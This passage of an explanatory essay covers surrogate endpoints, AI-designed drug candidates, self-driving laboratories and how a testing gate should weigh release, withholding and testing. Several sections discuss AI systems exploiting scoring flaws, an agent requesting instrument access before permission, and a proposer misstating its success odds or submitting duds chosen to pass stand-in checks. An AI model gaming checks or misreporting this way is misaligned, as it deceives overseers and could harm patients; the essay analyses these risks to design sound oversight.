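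A trial in people can also use a stand-in called a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as heart rhythm, that replaces an outcome patients care about, such as survival. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives.

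The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea, and randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Patients had taken the drugs for ten months on average. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the extra beats that served as the surrogate.

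Other surrogates, such as blood pressure, are more reliable. Many kinds of drug that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. But establishing that a surrogate is reliable takes long trials of several drugs, so a new one can't save time straight away. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, recalls from working at Merck how much evidence a company wanted before it would stop a programme because of a biological marker. Persuading a regulator to accept a marker as a trial's main result takes far more evidence.

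Researchers can study the medical records of millions of patients without running a new test, but the records show only that a treatment and an outcome occurred together. Studies in the 1980s and 1990s found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo, found no such protection. Women who chose hormones were already healthier and wealthier on average, which probably explains part of the difference between the results.

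AI adds another problem, because a system that searches hard for high scores will also find mistakes in the scoring. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a software flaw that gives it an enormous score, whatever its true value. A search of 1,000 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one of these. A search of a million will include about 100, and they will fill the top 100 places. A laboratory that tests the top 50 will do no better than by picking molecules at random, even if the software ranks all the others perfectly.

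*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) describes a milder version of this problem with software that scores how well molecules fit a protein. As the libraries grew from millions of molecules to billions, the best scores improved, but more molecules also ranked highly only because of scoring errors. Simple checks could reduce the problem. A system that designs its own molecules may need more careful checks, because it can change a design step by step towards features the software overrates. This doesn't require dishonesty, since the system's developers asked for higher scores.

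One defence is to use a second test that makes different mistakes, and to keep its results from the system that designs the candidates. Scannell co-founded the company Etheros to develop a type of compound that had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded studies of mice, rats, pigs and macaques, with damage ranging from spinal injury to normal ageing. Any one of these animal models could give misleading results, but they are unlikely to do so for the same reason. This is a sensible way to combine weak tests, although Scannell has a stake in the company and the compounds still have to work in patients.

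### AI-designed candidates in the laboratory

The liver-fibrosis study described earlier shows how far a good result in a stand-in test can advance a candidate. Gary Peltz's team asked Co-Scientist for proteins that might drive scarring by changing which genes are active. Co-Scientist proposed three targets, and the team tested drugs against them in organoids made from human liver cells (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). Two drugs reduced scarring, and one of them, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment, so doctors know a good deal about its side effects.

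Two of Co-Scientist's three choices succeeded and both of Peltz's own picks failed, but with so few tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99% for Co-Scientist and from 0% to 84% for Peltz. The organoids are also healthier than a patient's liver. The researchers triggered scarring by adding a substance, whereas patients usually develop scarring over years of heavy drinking, infection or other disease. A drug that prevents new scarring in a dish may not remove old scars.

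Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Several of its suggestions slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. The researchers had told the system to look for drugs that would do this in a particular cell line, and experts then chose which suggestions to test. The result therefore shows that the system and the experts together could find drugs that pass this stand-in test. Fast-growing cell lines have been a fairly good guide for some leukaemias but a poor one for most other cancers.

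Some AI designs have also passed animal tests. Drug Target Review (2026) describes a short protein fragment, designed with a system called CAMPER, that kills the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Used on mouse skin to prevent infection, it cut the number of drug-resistant bacteria about 300-fold. A mirror-image version cut the number about 23-fold when used to treat an established infection, a use closer to what most patients need. According to the article, antimicrobial drugs often work in animals but fail in people.

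Other AI-designed proteins are at an earlier stage. Drug Target Review reports that Novo Nordisk and two other companies are using Nvidia's Proteina-Complexa model to design proteins that bind to disease targets. The companies say they have tested designs in the laboratory, but the article gives no figure for how many bound.

But binding is itself a stand-in. A protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does. *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery* (Yin, Fu and Wang, 2025) lists confusing binding strength with biological activity among the field's main problems. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, stay there long enough and avoid affecting other proteins. Protein drugs can also provoke an immune reaction. A drug that avoids all these problems will still fail if its target doesn't drive the disease.

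Shaywitz points out that public databases list more than a million molecules known to be active against some biological target, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. The gap isn't a failure rate, because nobody tried to turn most of those molecules into drugs, but it suggests that a shortage of molecules that bind rarely holds up a new treatment. Shaywitz and co-authors calculated that improving success rates in trials, especially in phase 2, would help drug development most. Much AI work instead goes into finding molecules that bind, where data are plentiful and results come quickly.

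### Organoids and alternatives to animal tests

Organoids and organs-on-chips use human cells, which avoids the differences between species. The chips keep the cells alive in small channels with flowing fluid. The best evidence for both is in safety testing, where researchers can check them against drugs already known to be harmful or safe. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart et al., 2022) reports tests of 27 drugs on 870 chips made by the company Emulate. The chips flagged 87% of the tested drugs that damage people's livers and none of the safe ones. Some of the harmful drugs had looked safe in animals.

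That is much better than the filter in the earlier example, but 27 drugs is a small sample and Emulate's own scientists led the study. The sample also contained far more harmful drugs than safe ones, so it gives a better estimate of how many harmful drugs the chips catch than of how many safe ones they would wrongly reject. An industry group has published standards for judging such liver models, including pairs of similar drugs in which one is more toxic than the other. Scannell and colleagues praise the standards but note that they give little guidance on which doses to use.

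Regulators have become more willing to accept these methods. A December 2022 US law allowed companies to use cell tests, organ chips and computer models instead of animal tests when applying to start human trials. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies shorten or skip six-month toxicity studies in monkeys.

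These changes could save months of preclinical work, and they make sense for antibodies, which often bind only to human proteins and so behave differently in animals. The changes apply mainly to tests of whether a drug is safe enough to try in people. For some cancer drugs, regulators already allowed phase 1 trials with little animal evidence of benefit, and Scannell and colleagues argue that companies should use this freedom when their animal tests predict little. Dropping an uninformative stand-in saves its whole cost and loses almost no information, but the drug still needs trials in patients.

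## How much self-driving laboratories speed up testing

Stand-in tests save money by sending fewer candidates to an expensive experiment, while self-driving laboratories speed up the experiments. In these laboratories, software chooses each experiment using the results so far, and robots carry it out. If the software chooses well, the laboratory needs fewer experiments to find something that works. The robots can also reduce the time per experiment by working quickly or through the night. In the earlier formula for the cost of a success, (*g* + *t*)/*p*, better choices raise *p* and saving time lowers *t*.

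A laboratory can have either gain without the other. A chemist at an ordinary bench can use software to choose experiments, and robots can run experiments from a list that a chemist wrote in advance.

### Choosing the next experiment

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, reaction time and ratio of ingredients that give the highest yield. Trying ten values of each would take 1,000 experiments. Self-driving laboratories commonly use Bayesian optimisation instead, which works like this:

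1. The laboratory runs a few experiments with settings spread across the whole range.
2. A statistical model uses the results to predict the yield at settings nobody has tried. Each prediction has a mean, which is the model's best guess, and a spread (a standard deviation), which is small near settings the laboratory has tested and large far from them.
3. The software scores each untried setting using both its mean and its spread.
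4. The laboratory tests the setting with the highest score, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

A common score is expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best result so far, counting a result that falls short as zero. If *b* is the best result so far, *m* the mean and *s* the spread, then

expected improvement = (*m* − *b*) × Φ(*z*) + *s* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*m* − *b*)/*s*

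Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. Suppose the best yield so far is 0.70, and the laboratory can test either candidate A or candidate B next.

| | Mean | Spread | Chance of beating 0.70 | Average gain if it does | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.15 | 37% | 0.103 | 0.038 |

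For A, *z* is 1, so the score is 0.02 × 0.841 + 0.02 × 0.242, or about 0.022. B will probably do worse than the best result so far, but if it does better, it could do much better. The laboratory should therefore test B first unless B costs more than about 1.8 times as much as A. If B costs three times as much, its expected improvement per unit of cost falls to 0.013, and A should go first.

The method depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty. If the model wrongly put B's spread at 0.05 instead of 0.15, B's score would drop to 0.004 and the laboratory would probably never test it.

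### How many experiments this saves

Researchers usually measure the speedup with an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the new method needs. For example, a random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of settings. A method with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12.

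In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched a database of scientific papers for "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies. Only about 40% of these had tried to measure the laboratory's performance against an alternative. From these studies the team collected 33 acceleration factors, which ranged from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6.

The factors tended to be larger for problems with more variables. This makes sense because ten values each of three variables give 1,000 combinations, while ten values each of six give a million, and random sampling keeps returning to poor regions that a model would have learned to avoid. But the trend is weak, since the factor of 100 came from a problem with four variables, and one with seven gave a factor of only 3.

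The software's advantage over random sampling also changes during a search. Adesiji and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods' best results was widest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables, and then narrowed.

In 19 of the 33 cases behind the median of 6, the reference method was random sampling, and in six more it was a grid or another evenly spread set of experiments. Chemists usually start from conditions that worked for similar reactions, so the software's advantage over a good chemist is probably smaller than its advantage over random sampling.

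Only seven of the factors came from new physical experiments. Another 19 came from replaying old data, where the software looks up a measured result instead of running the experiment, and seven came from computer models. Replays are cheap, but the software can choose only from settings that somebody thought worth testing. Replays don't seem to have inflated the median, though, since the replayed cases have a median of 5 and the physical ones a median of 18. Two of the physical factors come from a single study, which gives either 18 or 56 depending on which result counts as the target. Researchers may also be less keen to publish an expensive comparison that their own system lost.

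Only one of the 33 factors compares Bayesian optimisation directly with human experts. It is 1.3, for a problem with one variable, on which the people needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. In a harder test with ten variables, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to improve the yield of a reaction using data from earlier experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. So software may save little testing on simple problems but a lot on complicated ones, especially if a chemist chooses the first few experiments.

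All these studies were searches for the best of many settings, and such a search can skip most of the settings. But someone who needs to know whether one particular molecule is toxic has to test that molecule, so choosing experiments better doesn't help, though making them cheaper or faster does.

### A working laboratory

A newer version of the A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory whose first discoveries chemists disputed, shows how fast robots can work. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solid materials that conduct lithium ions, which could replace the liquid in batteries. Traces of moisture ruin many of these compounds, so the robots work in a sealed box filled with nitrogen.

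For each sample, the robots take about 19 minutes to weigh out the powders, 20 minutes to mix them, and 37 minutes to grind the heated product and prepare it for an X-ray scan. Heating takes 21 hours on average, so even infinitely fast robots would cut the total time for these steps by only 6%, from just over 22 hours to 21.

The laboratory gets round this by heating several samples at once. Its two furnaces hold up to six samples each, so it could process almost 14 a day if both were always full. But it made and measured 352 samples in 53 days, between six and seven a day. Samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating schedule, which may explain part of the gap. People also had to seal each X-ray sample under plastic film by hand, and the conductivity tests were only partly automated. Fei and colleagues write that they could have automated everything but chose not to because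 of cost, reliability and the need to change things easily.

AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed most of the samples. A sample counted as a success if it conducted well enough and consisted mostly of the intended type of crystal. The first 75 samples the agents proposed included one success (1.33%), and the last 75 included four (5.33%). If the improvement is real, the laboratory went from needing 75 samples per success to needing about 19. But if each of the five successes had been equally likely to fall in either group, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time.

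The agents made one of their better decisions while working on a mixture containing manganese and scandium. An early version conducted poorly, and the X-ray scan suggested that some of the ingredients had not reacted. In response, an agent raised the temperature in steps from 450°C to 550°C, and a closely related mixture then conducted about three times as well. The agents also often explained differences in conductivity by how the metal atoms were ordered, but the laboratory had no instrument that could check this.

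Argonne National Laboratory has automated a smaller part of air-sensitive battery research. A robot in an air-free box handles the liquids for experiments on how quickly a charged molecule reacts with different solvents. These experiments avoid the long wait for a furnace, but the robot can't make a solid electrolyte.

Heating samples in parallel also makes it harder to save samples by learning from each result. If a random search needed 60 samples, the Berkeley laboratory would fill both furnaces five times, which takes 105 hours of heating. If software that learns from every result needed only ten, heating them one after another would take 210 hours, twice as long. In practice the agents choose samples in batches, which is quicker, but they choose each sample before seeing the results of the others in the same batch.

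### Throughput and cost

Other laboratories report much higher numbers, partly because their experiments are much smaller, so their figures can't be fairly compared with 352 heated powders. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Each experiment uses one of the 1,536 tiny wells on a plate, where robots treat living cells and photograph them. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tests 30 catalysts in two hours.

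Scientific American also writes that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but doesn't explain the basis for this figure. In its first long run, the A-Lab ran 353 recipes in 17 days. That is 100 times a chemist's pace only if the chemist finishes one recipe every five days, and a chemist can also heat several samples in a furnace at once.

A high number of experiments is useful only if the results are valid. A laboratory could double its attempts without confirming any more claims. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately.

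Few laboratories publish what they cost, but Scientific American gives two prices. A system at the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, which studies the microbes in cows' stomachs, cost $1 million and runs with one engineer and one microbiologist. A much larger system from Ginkgo Bioworks, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state, cost $47 million.

An automated laboratory can make tests cheap, but only if it processes many samples. Suppose a $1 million laboratory lasts five years and processes 2,400 samples a year, about the rate of the newer Berkeley laboratory. The equipment then costs $83 per sample. Two staff who cost $150,000 a year each would add $125 per sample, more than the equipment. A $47 million system that also lasted five years would have to process about 113,000 samples a year to match the $83 equipment cost.

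### When robots fail

A robot that rarely fails at any one step can still fail to finish many experiments. If each step works 99% of the time, a 20-step procedure works 82% of the time and a 100-step procedure works 37% of the time. To finish a 100-step procedure 90% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

Some failures stop the laboratory. When a rack jams at the A-Lab overnight, a graduate student gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. If nobody can fix it until morning, the laboratory may lose eight hours. Losing eight hours once a week would take up less than 5% of the laboratory's time, but losing them every night would take up a third.

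Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, tested a way for people to make such repairs remotely. Volunteers used a joystick-like 3D mouse to steer a robot arm through three staged faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. They tended to finish faster when separate buttons controlled some of the arm's rotations. The study was small and measured how well people steered the arm, not how much working time a laboratory would save.

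Other failures are harder to notice. If a robot fails to pick up any liquid, the instrument may find no product, and the software may record a good candidate as a failure. One defence is to check each step as it happens. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) required an AI agent to write down what it thought a robot arm had just done, then check with an instrument or camera. During one procedure, the agent wrote that the arm was holding a lid, but the camera showed the lid on the bench. The arm picked it up again and carried on.

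### The effect on a whole research programme

Suppose one cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing a sample takes people 100 hours. If robots take over 70 of those hours and work ten times faster, the cycle takes 37 hours (seven of robot work and 30 of human work), which is 2.7 times faster. If good software also cuts the number of cycles by a factor of six, the whole series of experiments (a campaign) runs about 16 times faster.

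But a research programme also includes choosing a problem, raising money, scaling up production, running final tests and, for drugs, waiting for clinical trials. Suppose campaigns take up one year of a five-year programme. Running them 16 times faster shrinks that year to about three weeks, but the programme still takes just over four years, so it is only 1.23 times faster. Even if the campaigns took no time, the programme would be 1.25 times faster.

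The table repeats the calculation for different amounts of automation, assuming throughout that the robots are ten times faster than people and that the software saves a factor of 6.

| Share of each cycle automated | Speed-up of a cycle | Speed-up of a campaign | Programme, if campaigns take a fifth of its time | Programme, if campaigns take half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 11 | 1.22 | 1.83 |
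| 70% | 2.7 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 32 | 1.24 | 1.94 |
| 100% | 10 | 60 | 1.24 | 1.97 |

Going from 50% automation to full automation makes a campaign more than five times faster but hardly changes the length of the programme. The same change would shorten the programme much more if campaigns took up a larger share of it. A team tuning the recipe for a coating might spend most of its time on experiments that robots can run, whereas a team developing a drug spends much more of its time on trials in people.

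The 16-fold figure is also on the high side. It relies on an acceleration factor measured mostly against random sampling, and on the assumption that a sixth as many experiments means a sixth of the waiting, which isn't true when the alternative is to run many samples in parallel. But robots can work at night and at weekends, which could save more time than the table shows if human steps rarely delay them.

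### Setting up a new experiment

The table also leaves out the time needed to build the automated laboratory. *LabApprentice* cites one mobile-robot workflow that took more than a year to develop and debug. That time may not matter much if a laboratory uses the workflow for ten years, but engineers may have to redo much of the work if the next research question needs a different instrument.

In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to have AI agents do this engineering. A researcher gives the system a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of its equipment. The agents, which use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, build a simulated copy of the laboratory and work out which abilities are missing. They then write programs for the robots, test them in simulation and, with the researcher's approval, refine them on the real machines. Once a procedure works reliably, the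 system saves it as an ordinary program that runs without the AI model, because having the agents reason through every movement was too slow.

In one test, the system prepared 96 small samples to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. It sent 236 commands to a pipetting robot, then used an arm to seal the plate and move it into an instrument that measured the light for eight hours. In another test, it designed, printed and installed a missing holder for vials. The agents also modelled an existing chemistry platform, including its 28 fluid channels, in about 90 minutes.

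These results suggest that setup could become much faster, but they don't show by how much. The ninety minutes covered building the model but not preparing a complete experiment, and the platform already existed. The most ambitious demonstrations, such as a robot carrying samples between floors, were only simulated. Bai and colleagues write that the next step is to measure whether the system reduces the engineering and human help that new tasks need.

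People still had to help. Agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, or argued with each other until a person stepped in. Some devices failed without reporting an error. A camera couldn't show how far a needle should descend into a vial, so an operator had to help the agent find the right depth.

The robot arm in *LabApprentice* learned simpler jobs by practising on ordinary laboratory equipment. It took more than 21 minutes to pour 20 grams of liquid the first time, but less than nine minutes on the third pour, with a different target and the cup in a new place. In another task, liquid kept arriving after the arm had stopped pouring, so the arm saved a rule to stop earlier. The time fell by 22% to 59% across the tasks the arm repeated. It is still far slower than a person, who can pour a cup of liquid in seconds, so its benefit for now is flexibility.

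### Choosing experiments and acting on instruments

Language models encode a lot of chemistry, which could help them avoid pointless experiments that a purely statistical method might try. But they don't always learn from results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues that gave several AI agents shuffled results in place of the real ones. The agents' choices of experiment often didn't change, because they were relying on prior knowledge instead of the results.

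Hur and Lee propose passing the results through a statistical model, as in Bayesian optimisation, and using the language model to suggest promising regions and rule out impossible experiments. They also want the system to decide when an easier measurement is good enough. For example, a hardness test, which presses a hard point into the metal, takes much less effort than a tensile test, which pulls a sample apart. Within one family of alloys, hardness usually predicts strength, so the system would accept the prediction when its uncertainty was low and order the tensile test when it was high. However, a hardness test can miss pores that make the metal break early, so the prediction could be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty was low. The idea is sensible, but Hur and Lee have not yet reported results.

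*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests such judgement without using up materials. An AI agent designs its own experiments, and the benchmark returns readings based on the records of real laboratories. The benchmark does not test whether the agent could carry out those experiments.

An agent that controls real equipment can do more damage than one that only gives advice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can break an instrument, waste scarce materials or hurt someone. Reviewing every command by hand would prevent much of this, but the laboratory could then run only as fast as people could review the commands.

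In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in which a researcher approves limits before the campaign begins, including which samples the agent may use and how many measurements it may make. The agent can then work within those limits without asking again. Separate software checks every request, so the agent never controls the instrument directly, and the researcher can stop everything at any time.

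The team tested the system on a plate of 28 samples from a dye-making reaction. The agent chose the order of measurements, interpreted the results and produced usable data for 26 samples. It correctly flagged the other two as probable failures of sample transfer. It once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples for measurement. The checking software refused 12 requests in the first hour, including one the agent made before it had permission to use the instrument.

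In this campaign the researcher told the agent to measure every sample, so it could not save any experiments. When the team later replayed the data, the agent reached the best sample at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. This is an acceleration factor of about 2, but on a very small problem.

The safeguards also lacked a way to amend approved limits. When the researcher decided to allow 30 measurements instead of 20, someone changed the number directly in the records, bypassing the approval process. The change was harmless and made by an authorised person, but anyone able to edit the records could have changed the limits.

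### Waiting for cells and chemicals

Robots can't speed up a process that takes a fixed time. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, so a test that follows them through five divisions takes about five days.

Batteries are a more extreme case. If one charge and discharge takes two hours, testing a battery for 1,000 cycles takes 83 days. A laboratory with enough equipment can test hundreds of batteries at once, but it still has to wait 83 days to learn how long they last. Four rounds of testing would take about 11 months. The laboratory could cut each round to just over eight days by predicting battery life from the first 100 cycles, but the prediction would be a stand-in for the full test, with the usual risks.

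Some of this waiting is unnecessary, however. Chemists often heat a sample for a standard time because they can't see when the reaction finishes. The A-Lab is installing a furnace that will monitor reactions as they happen. If a reaction finished after six hours, the robots could take the sample out then instead of after 21 hours.

### What builders and funders expect

Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares laboratory automation to self-driving taxis as they were about five years ago. Ginkgo already lets scientists submit an experiment online, get a price and have robots carry it out. In a joint project with OpenAI, an AI agent used Ginkgo's machines to run more than 36,000 different reactions for making proteins without living cells. The companies report that it cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Self-driving laboratories are best suited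 to this kind of problem, because the reactions are small and quick and the result is easy to measure.

Lila Sciences, a start-up, claims to have developed and improved an experimental cancer therapy for about 1% of the cost of the leading effort. Scientific American presents this as a company case study, not an independent result. Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, thinks the greatest discoveries depend more on intelligence than on the number of experiments. If he is right, the largest gains would come from better ideas about what to test.

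Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, sees a choice between running many more experiments with the same 90% failure rate and building better models of disease, which his institute prefers. He worries that researchers on tight budgets will be tempted to train AI on whatever data already exist instead of paying to collect good data.

Gerbrand Ceder of the A-Lab describes a benefit that none of these calculations include. He says that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get quick answers stay engaged and ask different questions. If he is right, a faster laboratory might also improve its users' ideas.

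Governments are paying for some of this equipment. The $47 million system in Washington state is part of the Genesis Mission, a US programme that has awarded hundreds of millions of dollars to connect AI models, automated laboratories and scientific data. The National Science Foundation is working on shared standards for equipment and data, which could make it easier to connect instruments from different makers. Progress in the national laboratories is still gradual. Ilke Arslan, who helps lead the work at Argonne National Laboratory, estimates in the laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery* that humanoid robots might be doing experiments in 10 to 15 years.

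Michael Witherell, director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, wants to show that AI can double the pace of science. Running campaigns 16 times faster would double a research programme's speed only if those campaigns had previously taken up at least 53% of its time. Some materials projects may already meet that condition, but most drug programmes will not unless their trials get shorter too.

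## What a gate can promise when it cannot test everything

A gate that receives thousands of candidates and can run the decisive test on only a few dozen has to release or withhold the rest untested. It therefore cannot guarantee both that every candidate it releases works and that it withholds none that work.

### Release, withhold or test

Suppose a candidate has a probability *p* of being good. Releasing a good candidate brings a benefit *B*, releasing a bad one does harm *H*, and withholding a candidate brings neither. A test costs *t* and, for now, never makes a mistake. On average, the gate's three options are worth:

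- release untested: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*
- withhold untested: 0
- test, and release if good: *pB* − *t*

Before paying *t*, a gate that tests does better than one that withholds everything by *pB*, because it can release the good candidates. It does better than one that releases everything by (1 − *p*)*H*, because it stops the bad ones. Without a test, the gate would pick the better of the two untested options, so the test is worth only the smaller gain:

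value of a perfect test = min(*pB*, (1 − *p*)*H*)

Testing is worthwhile only if *t* is less than this quantity, which decision theorists call the value of information. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) traces the idea to Howard (1966) and DeGroot (1970). Doctors use the same reasoning. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a doctor should treat a patient without testing, test first, or do neither.

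Suppose a company uses AI to design coatings for garden chairs and heart implants. A good coating is worth $100,000, and a test costs $8,000. A bad chair coating peels and costs $40,000 in refunds. A bad implant coating injures patients, which we count as a $4 million loss. The table gives average values per coating in thousands of dollars.

| Coating | *p* | *H* | Release | Withhold | Test | Most a test is worth | Best choice |
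|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, from a poor design system | 5% | 40 | −33 | 0 | −3 | 5 | Withhold |
| Chair, from a good design system | 95% | 40 | 93 | 0 | 87 | 2 | Release |
| Implant, from a good design system | 95% | 4,000 | −105 | 0 | 87 | 95 | Test |

If the poor system sends 1,000 chair coatings, the gate withholds them all, including 50 good ones. Those 50 were worth $5 million, but finding them would have cost $8 million.

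If the good system sends 1,000 chair coatings, the gate releases them all, including 50 that peel. The refunds cost $2 million, a quarter of the price of testing. Releasing the coatings untested is a sensible business decision, but it isn't output gating, because they reach customers without passing a check. Doctors can also have good reason to act without a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that where malaria is common and no test is available, a fever is reason enough to treat a young child, since the disease can kill and the treatment is fairly cheap.

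The implants are the only case in which the gate tests every candidate. Testing all the coatings costs $8 million and stops 50 that would have caused $200 million of harm.

In general, testing pays when *p* lies between *t*/*B* and 1 − *t*/*H*, which is 8% to 80% for chairs and 8% to 99.8% for implants. When the laboratory is full, testing one coating means not testing another, so the true cost of a test exceeds its bill and both ranges narrow. At a true cost of $20,000, they shrink to 20–50% for chairs and 20–99.5% for implants. At $30,000, no chair coating is worth testing, and the gate releases those with more than about a 29% chance of being good and withholds the rest. So as a backlog grows, the gate withholds more good candidates and releases more bad ones, even if every decision is correct.

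Real tests make mistakes, so a test with sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* is worth *spB* − *f*(1 − *p*)*H* − *t*. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* uses the same kind of calculation for tuberculosis tests. With the earlier figures of 90% for *s* and 5% for *f*, testing an implant coating is worth $67,500 instead of $87,000. Out of 1,000 coatings, the gate rejects 95 good ones and releases two or three bad ones.

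If a bad implant did $40 million of harm, even a coating that passed the same test would be too risky to release, so testing would waste money and the gate should withhold every coating. Doctors sometimes skip a test for the opposite reason. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* advises treating some patients without testing them, because tuberculosis would still be likely enough to treat after a negative result.

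### Who estimates the chance of success

The gate needs a value for *p*, and the system that designed the coating may be the only source of an estimate. If the system claims a 99.9% chance that an implant coating is good, the gate will skip the test under the rule. If the true chance is 95%, about five percentage points lower, each release then loses $105,000 on average. A system could also block a good candidate by claiming a chance below 8%, because the gate would withhold the candidate untested and nobody would find out that it was good.

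The gate can instead build its own record by testing a random sample of what the system sends. If 60 coatings in a row pass a perfect test, that gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the system's coatings are good. Leaving implant coatings untested would require showing, with the same confidence, that at least 99.8% are good, which would take about 1,500 passes in a row and cost $12 million. A company that makes only a few hundred implant coatings would do better to test each one.

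A record is also weak evidence about new kinds of candidates. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. They conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, although the usual 95% confidence standard would support only a limit of about three failures per million miles. Either limit could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Similarly, a coating system's record may not hold after its developers update the system or ask it for a different type of coating.

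Drug regulators have a similar problem, because a company usually knows more about its drug than they do. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues that companies can exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a company knows that its drug is a placebo, a trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average, so it won't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average from the same trial.

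The 2022 paper proposes a contract that limits the company's reward according to the strength of its evidence. In this example, limiting sales to $200 million would remove the profit from testing a placebo. Requiring a second trial also discourages testing placebos. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing each trial, and the company runs the second only after passing the first, approval would have to be worth more than about $16 billion for testing the drug to be profitable on average.

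Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, modelled how the approval standard affects which companies run trials and what they report, and checked the model against public data on drug approvals. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) adds that a regulator that doesn't know what companies believe about their drugs can estimate its share of false approvals only if the companies' choices reveal those beliefs. Paying for a trial suggests that a company has some faith in its drug, because otherwise it would rather keep the money.

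When an AI system can submit a molecule for $1, the submission reveals almost nothing about whether the molecule will work, because the laboratory pays for the failure. Charging the system's owner for failed tests would make submissions more informative. But this would work only if the owner controlled what the system submitted, and it wouldn't deter someone who cared more about causing harm than making money.

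### When the proposer can choose what to submit

Even with a good estimate of *p*, a gate that uses stand-in tests also depends on the proposer not selecting duds that pass them. A stand-in's false-positive rate is an average over the duds that researchers used to measure it. Suppose a simulation passes 10% of ordinary duds. A proposer that can run the same simulation could submit only duds that pass, and a pass would then be no evidence that a candidate works.

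Lean, by contrast, should reject every invalid proof. However long a proposer searches for weak points, it gains nothing unless it finds a bug in the kernel. Anyone whose gate relies on a stand-in needs some reason to believe that the proposer has not searched for weak points or has not found any. Keeping the stand-in secret helps, but each result the gate returns reveals a little about the stand-in.

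Evidence from the proposer requires even more trust. Drug regulators accept trials that companies run themselves, but they can inspect hospitals, compare reports with patient records and prosecute fraud. An AI system that reports its own laboratory results needs similar supervision from people or instruments outside its control.

### Showing only that a candidate is safe

One reply is that a safety gate doesn't have to test whether a candidate works. If a predicted crystal fails to form, the chemist loses some powder and a day of furnace time. A gate that screens only for harm could let chemists try thousands of predicted crystals, as long as it ruled out those likely to explode or release poisonous gas.

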